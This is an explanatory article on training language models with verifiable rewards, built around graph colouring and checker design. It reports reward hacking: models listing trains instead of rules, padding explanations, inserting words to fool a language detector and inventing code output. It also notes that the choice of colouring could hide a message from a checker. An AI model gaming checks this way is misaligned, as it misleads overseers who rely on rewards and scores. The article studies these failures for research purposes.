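After training, the model gave valid answers more often than OpenAI's much larger o3, which did so 91.5% of the time, but o3 scored higher on quality, at 76.9. Outside subset selection, the trained model's quality improved almost entirely because more of its answers were valid, with little improvement in the valid answers themselves.

For several of these tasks, a valid answer mostly requires careful bookkeeping. In the travelling salesman problem, any order that visits every city once is a valid tour, yet the untrained model produced one for only 4% of problems with about 50 cities. Training on that problem alone raised the figure to 100%, but the quality was at most 29, which corresponds to tours roughly three times as long as the heuristic's. The model had apparently learned little about choosing a short route.

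The trained model can be compared with trivial answers on the graph tasks too. If the heuristic colours a 36-vertex graph with seven colours, giving every vertex its own colour has a quality of 19%. The other two tasks ask for the largest clique and the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Two joined vertices are a valid answer to the first and two unjoined vertices to the second, with qualities of about 33% and 11% at typical test sizes. A solver that always gave such answers would therefore score 100% for validity and about 21% for quality on problems like these. The trained model's scores are not far from that, at 89.7% and 27.8%.

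This doesn't show that the model gave lazy answers, because the published scores combine the three graph tasks, and poor cliques could lower them even if the colourings were good. The last column also compares different sets of problems before and after training. The few valid answers before training probably came from the easiest problems, so the model may have improved more than the column suggests. The results also don't set a limit for RLVR in general, because the model was small and its answers were capped at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for trying alternatives.

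*Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the same work, tests what the quality ratio contributes. With a pass/fail reward for validity, the model gave valid answers to 86.6% of the problems, but its overall quality was only 17.8, or about 21 per valid answer. That is less than half the per-answer figure before training. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The checker was sound, but it tested only validity, so the model was not rewarded for better solutions.

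They also trained a copy of the model to imitate 10,000 solutions from a larger model, each at least half as good as the heuristic's. On the graph tasks, this copy gave valid answers only 35.0% of the time, but its quality score of 29.3 was slightly higher than that of the model trained by RLVR. Its valid answers were on average 84% as good as the heuristic's, so a model of this size can produce good solutions. RLVR produced valid answers more often, but the valid answers from imitation were better. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* uses both kinds of training. The model first imitates the solutions of specialised solvers, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for both validity and quality.

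On five other tests, covering logic, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, the average score of the copy trained by imitation fell from 50.4 to 38.4, while the RLVR model's rose to 53.6.

Even after training, the model gave an invalid answer to about one problem in 14. *Forge* also contains an invalid colouring, in its example of the colouring task. The example is a ring of four vertices, and the printed two-colour solution gives both ends of one edge colour 1 and both ends of another colour 2. Checking the four edges reveals the error, which is presumably a typesetting slip. Swapping the colours of the last two vertices makes the colouring proper.

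### Planted solutions

RLVR needs a great many problems, and written problems with known answers are expensive. Building one set of about 103,000 mathematics problems cost about $138,000 and took 127,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). For problems such as colouring, a generator can produce as many as needed by choosing an answer first and then building a problem that fits it.

To make a 3-colourable graph, the generator assigns one of three colours to each vertex, draws edges at random only between vertices of different colours, and outputs the graph without the colours. The hidden colouring, called a *planted solution*, guarantees that the problem has an answer without anyone having to solve it. *CORE* used graphs of this kind with 18 to 36 vertices and included each permitted edge with probability 0.28. The checker doesn't need the planted colouring, since it can accept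 any proper colouring.

A planted solution proves only that a certain number of colours is enough. Proving that a colouring is optimal is a different and harder kind of problem. *NP-Engine* builds its graphs around a planted colouring and describes it as optimal, but fewer colours may be enough. Its easiest graphs have up to 12 vertices, three or four planted colours and an edge density of about 0.2, so a 12-vertex graph has roughly 13 edges. A graph can need four colours only if it contains a group of vertices that each have at least three neighbours within the group, which is rare in graphs this sparse. Many of the graphs planted with four colours at this level must therefore be 3-colourable.

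Planting can also make a problem easier than it looks. In a large graph with three equal planted colour classes, two vertices of the same colour have on average twice as many common neighbours as two vertices of different colours, because their common neighbours can lie in two classes instead of one. A program can find the classes by counting common neighbours, and a model might learn to do the same. Its success on planted graphs would then be weaker evidence that it can colour graphs from other sources.

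### RLVE and adjustable difficulty

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 *environments* for *RLVE*, each made up of a problem generator, a prompt template and a checker. Several involve colouring, including *MinimumChromaticNumber*, *ColoringCounting* and *TreeColoring*. In some environments, such as sorting a list, the checker computes the answer by running a program, which the model is not allowed to do. Others use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, so nobody has to write a solver.

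One of these asks for a *Hamiltonian path*, a route along the one-way edges of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. The generator shuffles the vertices, adds an edge from each vertex to the next in the shuffled order, and then adds more edges at random to hide the route. The checker gives −1 if it cannot read the answer and −0.5 if the answer leaves out or repeats a vertex. Otherwise it counts how many of the N − 1 steps follow real edges. If the count is x, then

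reward = (x / (N − 1))⁵.

With 11 vertices there are ten steps. A path with nine real steps earns 0.59, one with five earns 0.03, and only a correct path earns 1. The fifth power keeps the reward for a half-right answer small but still separates failed attempts, so a group of failures can have different rewards and the model can learn from it. However, Zeng and colleagues report in the notes to their code that a plain pass/fail reward sometimes did slightly better than partial credit with little training.

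The main idea of *RLVE* is to adjust each environment's difficulty separately during training. Every environment starts at its easiest level. Once the model has made enough attempts at the hardest level it has reached, the training program adds the next level if the model's accuracy there is at least 90%. New problems come from the four highest levels reached so far, so the model always has some that it can solve and some that it mostly can't. In the Hamiltonian path environment, each level adds one vertex to the graph.

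In tests with sorting and multiplication, fixed difficulty failed in both ways the formula for mixed groups predicts. When all the problems were easy, the model mastered them, the share of groups with differing rewards fell to zero, and learning stopped. When the range of difficulty was very wide, learning continued, but most of the computation went to problems that were far too hard or too easy.

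Zeng and colleagues then took a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 hours raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original training problems for 3,600 hours raised it by only 0.49 points.

That comparison somewhat favours the method, because the model had already exhausted the original problems, and fresh problems of any kind might have helped. A fairer test took a model without such training and trained it for the same number of steps on either the 400 environments or the expensive set of mathematics problems. The model trained on the environments scored about two points higher, although no environment resembles the tests. Variety seems to matter more than quantity here. A single environment can produce unlimited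 problems, but models trained on 256 environments did better on 50 unseen ones than models trained on 16, four or one.

The problems are easy to generate, but writing the environments that produce them took a lot of human work. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models write the environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without people. The models often struggled to design tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, so the researchers wrote all 400 environments by hand.

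### The verifier's law

These results fit the AI researcher Jason Wei's proposal in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

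Colouring with a fixed number of colours has the first four properties. *NP-Engine* adds the fifth by counting colours, and the weak results of the pass/fail version suggest that ranking matters a great deal for optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) bases the reward on each solution's rank within its group of rollouts, so it needs no heuristic solver and works even when nobody knows a good solution to compare with.

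As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because if nearly all benchmarks are easy to verify, their record doesn't show how much worse AI does on tasks that are hard to verify.

Factoring large numbers is a more serious difficulty for the law. The task is to find two 300-digit primes given their product. Checking an answer takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests, and a generator can make endless problems by multiplying random primes. But there are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes with 300 digits, so a model that guesses will in practice never be right. Every rollout will score zero, and training will not change the model.

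The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". No published method factors such numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, and nobody has proved that none exists. So we can't apply the law to factoring until we know whether a fast method exists, which is what we wanted to find out. A fast check makes it possible to reward success, but the model has to succeed sometimes, or at least fail in ways that a checker can usefully tell apart.

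### Getting past zero

How often a model succeeds depends on the model as well as the problem, and a model can fail every time even on a simple problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten vertices each and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Choosing an arm at random and following it correctly would succeed one time in ten, but the model never succeeded. Ordinary RLVR did not improve it, and neither did three methods designed for scarce rewards. Two of these methods give credit for individual steps, but they judge a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely, and the model had no successes from which to estimate this.

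Training worked when half of the problems were made easier, with five arms of five vertices. The model solved some of these from the start, and what it learned carried over to the large stars. Other easy problems didn't help. With only two arms, the model learned to try two arms and then answer, and with arms of only two vertices, it learned to look up the answer in the list of edges. Both habits earn full reward on the easy problems but fail on the hard ones.

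Partial credit can also help a model start learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an invented language, which it had failed to solve in 128 attempts per problem. With a pass/fail reward, the model did not improve. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but after about 100 steps the model stopped improving, and almost none of its programs passed every test. The researchers then switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

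A model that fails in all 128 attempts may still have a small but useful chance p of succeeding on each attempt. If p is 1 in 10,000, 128 attempts will usually all fail. But Sun and colleagues ran 768 rollouts in every training step, so 450 steps would include about 35 successes. The early phase of partial credit may only have needed to raise p to around that level.

Neither remedy is certain to work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs, with tests as the checker. After the engineers had made the training stable, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the average reward stayed at about 0.18. The model had not learned to fix any new bugs. There were only about 280 problems. Each attempt also involved about ten commands, and the final reward did not show which commands had mattered.

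Neither remedy is enough for factoring large numbers. A model could start with small numbers and learn to try one possible divisor after another, but for a product of two 300-digit primes this method would take more steps than any computer could carry out. A generator that chose the primes could also give partial credit for each correct digit. Some rollouts would then score higher than others, so the updates would no longer be zero. But the higher scores would come from luck, and digits that were right for one number don't help with the next unless there is a pattern that the model can find.

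Colouring lies somewhere in between. Many graphs are easy to colour, and a count of clashing edges gives partial credit on the hard ones. But a trained model is a polynomial-time program if the length of its answers grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. If P ≠ NP, no such model can reliably find a 3-colouring of every 3-colourable graph, however much it is trained. Because a model's output is partly random, the argument strictly needs a slightly stronger assumption, which most complexity theorists also accept. Training can still make a model good at colouring the kinds of graph it is trained on.

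## Checkers that test less than was meant: the train puzzles and the access rules

Training makes whatever the checker rewards more common, so a model can learn to exploit a fault in the checker as readily as it learns the task. Even the short colouring checker is easy to get wrong. For example, it might skip every edge that has an uncoloured end, perhaps because the programmer wanted to stop it crashing. It might never compare the number of colours with k. Or it might read the edges from the model's restatement of the problem, a risk described in the first section.

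With the first fault, a model could learn in small steps to hand in an empty timetable. A random assignment of three slots to the ring of five exams is proper about 12% of the time. If the model leaves one exam blank, a random assignment of the other four passes 30% of the time. With two blank exams that don't clash with each other, the pass rate is 67%, and with three blank it is 100% if the remaining two don't clash. Rollouts with more blanks earn more on average at each step, so training keeps making blanks more common. The second fault is quicker to exploit, because giving each exam its own slot always passes.

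A programmer can find faults like these by running the checker on a few answers she knows are wrong. It is harder to notice when a checker meets its specification but the specification leaves out something the user wanted.

### The choice among valid timetables

Suppose a student sits three exams and the school has six consecutive slots. A proper colouring only has to put her exams in different slots. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to do this, and 24 of them give her three exams in a row. A correct colouring checker accepts all 120, because colours are labels with no order.

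The check is a one-sided test of what the school wants, in the sense used in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Failing it shows that a timetable is bad, but passing it shows only that the timetable has none of the faults the check covers. The school can add a rule about consecutive exams to the checker. It can also shuffle the slots after the check, since a proper colouring stays proper when the colours swap names. The solver then can't choose which slot a group of exams gets, but it still decides which exams share a slot.

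This freedom matters more if the solver might have aims of its own. The 14-vertex graph in the GPT-4 transcript has 3,456 proper colourings with three colours, so the choice of one can encode 11 bits, enough to send any two-letter message to another program that knows the code. Checking the colouring can't reveal the message, and a pass/fail reward doesn't discourage sending it, because every proper colouring gets the same reward.

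### Rules for sorting trains

In the timetable example the solver still has to solve the stated problem, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which models could skip it. Each puzzle lists some trains and the properties of their cars, such as colour, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Correct rules can take many forms, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a reference solution. It accepts the rule if it picks out all the eastbound trains and no others.

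Some models listed the trains instead. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on up to train 9. Every label is correct, so the checker accepts the list, although it gives no rule for classifying other trains. GPT-5 once gave a list disguised as a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues take the disguise as a hint that training rewards concealment. But the task required a rule, so the model may only have been putting its list in that form.

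The researchers detect such answers by renaming the objects. Train 0 might become t1 and its car c1, while the colours and other properties stay the same. They apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, because it mentions no names, but a list of names fails. An answer that passes the ordinary check but fails after renaming counts as a *shortcut*. The test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose workings are secret.

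The renaming test is one-sided too, because a model could pass it by listing the trains by description, such as "the one with two red cars". Trying the rule on new trains would probably expose the list, but someone would have to know the right labels for those trains. The renaming test also makes sense only where names should not matter. A graph colouring has to refer to particular vertices, so every proper colouring would fail it.

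The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Extra effort also produced more real solutions. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5-mini found a rule that still worked after renaming for 8% of puzzles at low effort, 23% at medium effort and 44% at high effort.

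Most of the shortcuts came from one small model, GPT-5-nano, which took 368, while GPT-5 took four. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for 3% and a shortcut for 74%. The ordinary checker would therefore have given it about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%, which came almost entirely from real rules. Anyone who chose a model by these scores would have picked GPT-5-nano, even though it was the worst reasoner in the GPT-5 family.

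None of the models trained without RLVR took shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three open Olmo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. The third, Olmo 3.1, had a longer version of the same training and took 13 shortcuts.

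Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. One copy got its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the check on renamed puzzles. The researchers then scored both copies with both checks, out of a maximum of 10 points. The first copy's two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its ordinary score kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

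Helff and colleagues point out that they studied only one kind of puzzle and could train only a small model, so larger models may behave differently. They also can't tell whether a model that uses the shortcut works it out explicitly in its reasoning.

### Access rules with an exact reward

The renaming test catches one kind of bad answer, but it doesn't measure how good the others are. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. They then made the reward worse in seven ways and tracked the true quality during training.

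In this task, access rules decide whether a software agent may take an action such as sending an email. Each situation is described by ten features, including the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. The features combine to give 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute the decision for each. The model has to explain a given decision in two to four sentences.

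A set of features is *sufficient* if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are, and *minimal* if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. The exact reward depends on the features that the explanation cites. *Precision*, P, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. *Recall*, R, is the share of a minimal set that the explanation covers, taking whichever set gives the highest figure. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision,

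reward = 2PR / (P + R).

If three features determine a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, then P = 3/8, R = 1 and the reward is about 0.55.

The seven degraded checkers imitate common shortcuts in building a reward. The first tests only whether the explanation states the right decision. The second tests whether the cited features are sufficient, and the third measures recall but not precision. The fourth randomly misreads which features the explanation cites, and the fifth confuses similar features. The sixth uses an outdated copy of the rules that is missing one rule, and the seventh uses a language model to read the explanation.

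Arunkumar and colleagues compare the checkers before any training by calculating each one's *selection error*. This is how often the checker ranks the worse explanation higher in pairs that differ in true quality, with a tie counting as half. A selection error of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose again that three features settle a decision. An exact explanation cites only those three, a partial one cites two of them, and a padded one cites all three plus five others. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.55. The sufficiency checker gives the exact and padded explanations full marks and the partial one less. It correctly ranks the exact explanation above the partial one, but it ties the exact explanation with the padded one and wrongly ranks the padded explanation above the partial one. Its selection error on these three pairs is (0 + ½ + 1) / 3 = 0.5. On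 the researchers' much larger set, it was about 0.21.

Rankings matter because GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group. If a checker marks every explanation 0.3 too low, the advantages stay the same. But if it ranks padded explanations above precise ones, training teaches the model to pad its explanations.

Each training run lasted 150 steps and started from the same model, which had a true quality of 0.731 on rules not used in training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

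| Checker used in training | Selection error | Steps without signal | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.192 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% of features misread | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
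| Similar features merged | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as reader | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency check, the flawed reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, raising the average number cited from 6.0 to 7.5. The explanations did not get longer, so someone monitoring only their length would have missed the padding.

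The checker that tested only the decision failed differently, because nearly every rollout gave the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, the whole group therefore earned the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from. The checker's score was perfect throughout, but true quality ended about where it started.

The checker with a missing rule gave scores about 0.3 too low, but it ranked explanations almost correctly and did no harm. The language model that read the explanations also did no harm, but that result comes from a single run.

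### Which findings replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software, two base models and various other settings. In all ten new runs, training with the sufficiency check produced lower true quality than training with the exact reward, and in seven of them the difference was more than two standard errors. The model padded its explanations each time. Checking only the decision again left most steps without a signal, and the missing rule and merged features were again harmless. For the same selection error, checkers that overrated explanations also did more damage than checkers that underrated them, though the new data are too few to estimate how much more.

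The size of the damage from the sufficiency check did not replicate. It was about 0.22 in the original experiment but between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. One model showed little damage until they gave it better preparatory training, and then the damage was clear. A model may need some skill before it can exploit a checker. All the models were small, with about four billion parameters.

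A further test raises doubts about the exact reward itself. When the researchers tried their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest average score, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, and the formula gives that a high score on those policies. The lead was within the margin of error, but nobody wanted such explanations. Although the program calculates the reward exactly, somebody still had to choose what the formula counts as a good explanation.

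### How much error can training tolerate?

Every checker outside the simplest tasks makes some mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much they matter. The optimistic case starts from random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, suppose that a checker rejects a fixed share FN of right answers and accepts a fixed share FP of wrong ones, whatever else the answers contain. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

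J = 1 − FN − FP.

If J is positive, right answers still get more reward on average, so training makes them more common and the checker's errors only slow this down. If J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, it makes wrong answers more common. GPT-4 accepted about 4% of right colourings and 7% of wrong ones, so its J was about −0.03. If its errors had been random, the theory predicts that a model trained on its verdicts would have got steadily worse until it was almost always wrong, though slowly, because J was so close to zero.

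Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a small model that solved 12.8% of a set of Python problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with a correct checker, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. The results moved in the directions the theory predicted, but the runs with noisy checkers were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

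In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that a model lost less than one percentage point when they inverted the rewards of a whole group of rollouts 20% of the time, though the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three points. At 30%, it lost about two points. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so inverting groups with probability p shrinks the average signal to 1 − 2p of its normal size, or 60% when p is 20%. Inverting 10% of individual rollouts seemed to do more damage, lowering the best score by about 3.6 points. The effect of random misreadings can therefore depend heavily on where they occur. In the access-rule experiment, misreading 15% of features affected about 80% of explanations, because each explanation had ten features.

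Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute some of the most striking evidence for tolerance. Earlier researchers had trained a model on mathematics problems with only wrong answers in the answer key and found that it did almost as well as with the right ones. Zhu and Kang checked that answer key and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When they removed those answers, the trained model scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They also corrected human errors in 372 of a set of 600 database questions. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

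The two sides mostly study different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they say their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases. A wrong answer in an answer key is repeated every time the problem comes up. Real checkers also tend to repeat their mistakes. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that false positives from software tests recur on the same tasks.

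Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and repeated errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise correct checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a checker that rejected every right answer written in English. Under that checker, one model learned to answer in Chinese, another learned to insert repetitive words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language, and both then learned arithmetic.

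Repeated false positives were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and still did the sum, so it improved for a while and then stopped. When the word was "python", the model wrote some code, made up the code's output, and ended up almost never getting the sum right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

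The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tested one checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker gave fewer false positives at first but worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards always overestimating or always underestimating. A correct check at one step in ten was enough to help where learning had stalled, but they needed one every second step to prevent the collapse.

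Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker makes a mistake than on whether the model can find the mistake and reproduce it. This fits the train puzzles and the padding well. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most are about mathematics or programming.

### False positives and false negatives in training

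The first section's claim that false positives do more harm is mostly true in training, for an additional reason. A model can learn to avoid whatever makes a checker reject right answers, as the one that switched to Chinese did, and it loses nothing by doing so. But if it learns to produce whatever makes a checker accept wrong answers, it can be rewarded without giving right ones. Rad and colleagues found a small difference even when the errors were random. With J fixed at 0.3, their model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

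But Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues added random errors of both kinds to school mathematics problems and found false negatives more damaging. False negatives are also common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four versions of standard mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equal in value to the reference. In another study they review, repairing such errors raised a model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. If a checker rejects every answer to some kind of problem, the model gets no signal from those problems.

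A programmer can find some of these errors without knowing how to solve the problems. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its value, such as by writing 1/2 as 0.5. If the checker rejects the new version, that is certainly a false negative. If the checker accepts a rewrite that does change the value, that is a false positive. A programmer can test the colouring checker in a similar way, by confirming that it still accepts a proper colouring after two colours are swapped throughout and rejects it after two neighbours are given the same colour.

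### Errors that the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a supervisor can't, in general, detect an exploited checker from the training record alone, for example from a sudden rise in reward. Two worlds could have the same model and checker, but with every accepted answer right in one and some wrong in the other. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record will raise the alarm equally often in both worlds.

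The reward can rise while the model gets worse. If the checker accepts a share p of answers and a share q of those are wrong, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up by 30 points, but the share of right answers falls from 45% to 40%.

The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about which answers are right. A person who reads "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" knows that something is wrong because she knows what the puzzle was for. The renaming test provides some of this knowledge automatically. Moya and colleagues add such information through audits, in which someone determines which of a sample of accepted answers are right. They use the results to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this.

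An audit can be small. If 3% of accepted answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. Zhu and Kang used this reasoning when they found no mistakes in a final sample of 100 from their data. During training, however, a clean audit soon goes out of date, because a model that has just found a shortcut may use it far more often a few hundred steps later.

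## Claims that no colouring exists: reasoning models and a 449-vertex graph

In the cases so far, the model gave the checker a colouring, a rule or an explanation to check. But a model may also answer that the graph has no proper colouring with the colours allowed. A program that compares the colours at the two ends of every edge cannot check that answer, even if it is true.

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, measured how often such answers are wrong. They tested six *reasoning models* from early 2025 or shortly before, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model received 500 random graphs with eight vertices and 14 to 23 edges, and had to colour each graph with four colours or say that this was impossible. Four colours were enough for 306 of the graphs. The models answered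 each problem five times in each of two wordings, one about vertices and edges and the other about eight people at a party who don't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends.

A model can make three kinds of mistake. It can give a colouring for a graph that has no proper one, give an improper colouring for a graph that has a proper one, or claim that a colourable graph has no proper colouring. The edge check always catches the first two. The third was the most common for nearly every model.

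Error rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the party wording. OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both set to high reasoning effort, made no errors in 2,500 answers to the mathematical wording. In the party wording, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini made five.

### Invented edges

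Heyman and Zylberberg read the chains of thought and found that the models often relied on edges that the prompt did not list. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake as a critic in 2023, when it reported clashes between vertices that no edge joined.

An invented edge adds a restriction. Any proper colouring the model finds despite it is also proper for the real graph, so the mistake does harm only when the real graph has proper colourings but the graph with the extra edge has none. Forgetting an edge removes a restriction and can lead to improper colourings, which were much rarer.

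One of the sample prompts in the paper shows how a single invented edge can lead a model to conclude wrongly that no colouring exists. The graph has vertices numbered 0 to 7 and 21 edges. Vertices 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all joined to one another, except that there is no edge between 5 and 7. If a model wrongly includes that edge, these five vertices would need five colours, so four would be too few. The actual graph has 72 proper colourings with four colours. One of them puts 0, 2 and 4 in the first colour, 5 and 7 in the second, 1 and 6 in the third and 3 in the fourth. All 72 give 5 and 7 the same colour, so an edge between them would rule out all of these colourings.

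In the mathematical wording, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" in 39 of 1,530 attempts at colourable graphs. In 33 of these answers, it had invented edges that would have made the answer right. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 false claims in the party wording, but of only 17 of Grok 3 Mini's 143 at low effort in the mathematical wording. The researchers found these cases by searching the text with a program and reviewing the matches by hand, so the counts are probably a little low. Even so, most of Grok's false claims seem to have had another cause.

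A chain of thought doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that used only the final answers. The models had most often invented the edge between the last two vertices, 6 and 7 (or George and Heather at the party). The researchers generated 400 colourable graphs that lacked this edge and would become uncolourable if it were added. Nearly every model made more errors on these than on 400 other colourable graphs with the same numbers of edges. This is good evidence that the invented edges cause wrong answers.

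It also replaced an explanation from Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), published a few months before. There, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made most errors on graphs that are hard to colour one vertex at a time without backtracking, and the researchers concluded that the models were weak at exploring alternatives. But those graphs also tended to have more edges. When they compared graphs with the same number of edges, the models did slightly better on the ones that needed more backtracking, which nobody has explained.

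### Larger graphs

The two best models made few errors on graphs with eight vertices, so Heyman and Zylberberg gave them 500 graphs with 12 vertices, 47 to 56 edges and six colours. The error rates were much higher than before, but still no more than a few percent. Most errors were again false claims that no colouring existed, and the edge the models most often invented again joined the last two vertices.

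Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle of increasing size, one of which was graph colouring. They report that, across the puzzles, accuracy held steady up to some size and then fell sharply, often by more than 50%. They interpret this fall as a sign that the models follow brittle rules of thumb instead of an algorithm.

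That doesn't follow, because a solver that follows a correct algorithm but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps will finish 24 steps without a mistake 79% of the time and 200 steps only 13% of the time. So we should expect a steep fall from any solver with a small, steady error rate. This especially affects claims that no colouring exists, because ruling out every colouring usually takes many more steps than writing one down.

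### A third verdict

A checker needs a third verdict, "unresolved", in addition to "accept" and "reject", for answers that come without evidence either way. If a model answers only that no colouring exists, rejecting the answer is wrong whenever the graph has no colouring, and accepting it leaves the claim unchecked.

The program has to supply this verdict because models seldom do. In Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier experiments, only one of six models, Llama 3.1 405B, ever declined to give a definite answer, and it did so in about 1.5% of its answers to one set of seven-vertex problems. Models also tended to do worse on graphs with no colouring when told to colour the graph than when asked whether it could be coloured.

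A bare "no" from a good model is still some evidence, but its strength depends on how many of the problems are colourable. Suppose a model answers "no" for every uncolourable graph and for 20% of the colourable ones. On the 500 graphs above, it would answer "no" about 255 times, and 76% of those answers would be right. If 450 of the 500 graphs were colourable, which may be closer to what a school asks its timetabling software, only 36% of the same model's "no" answers would be right.

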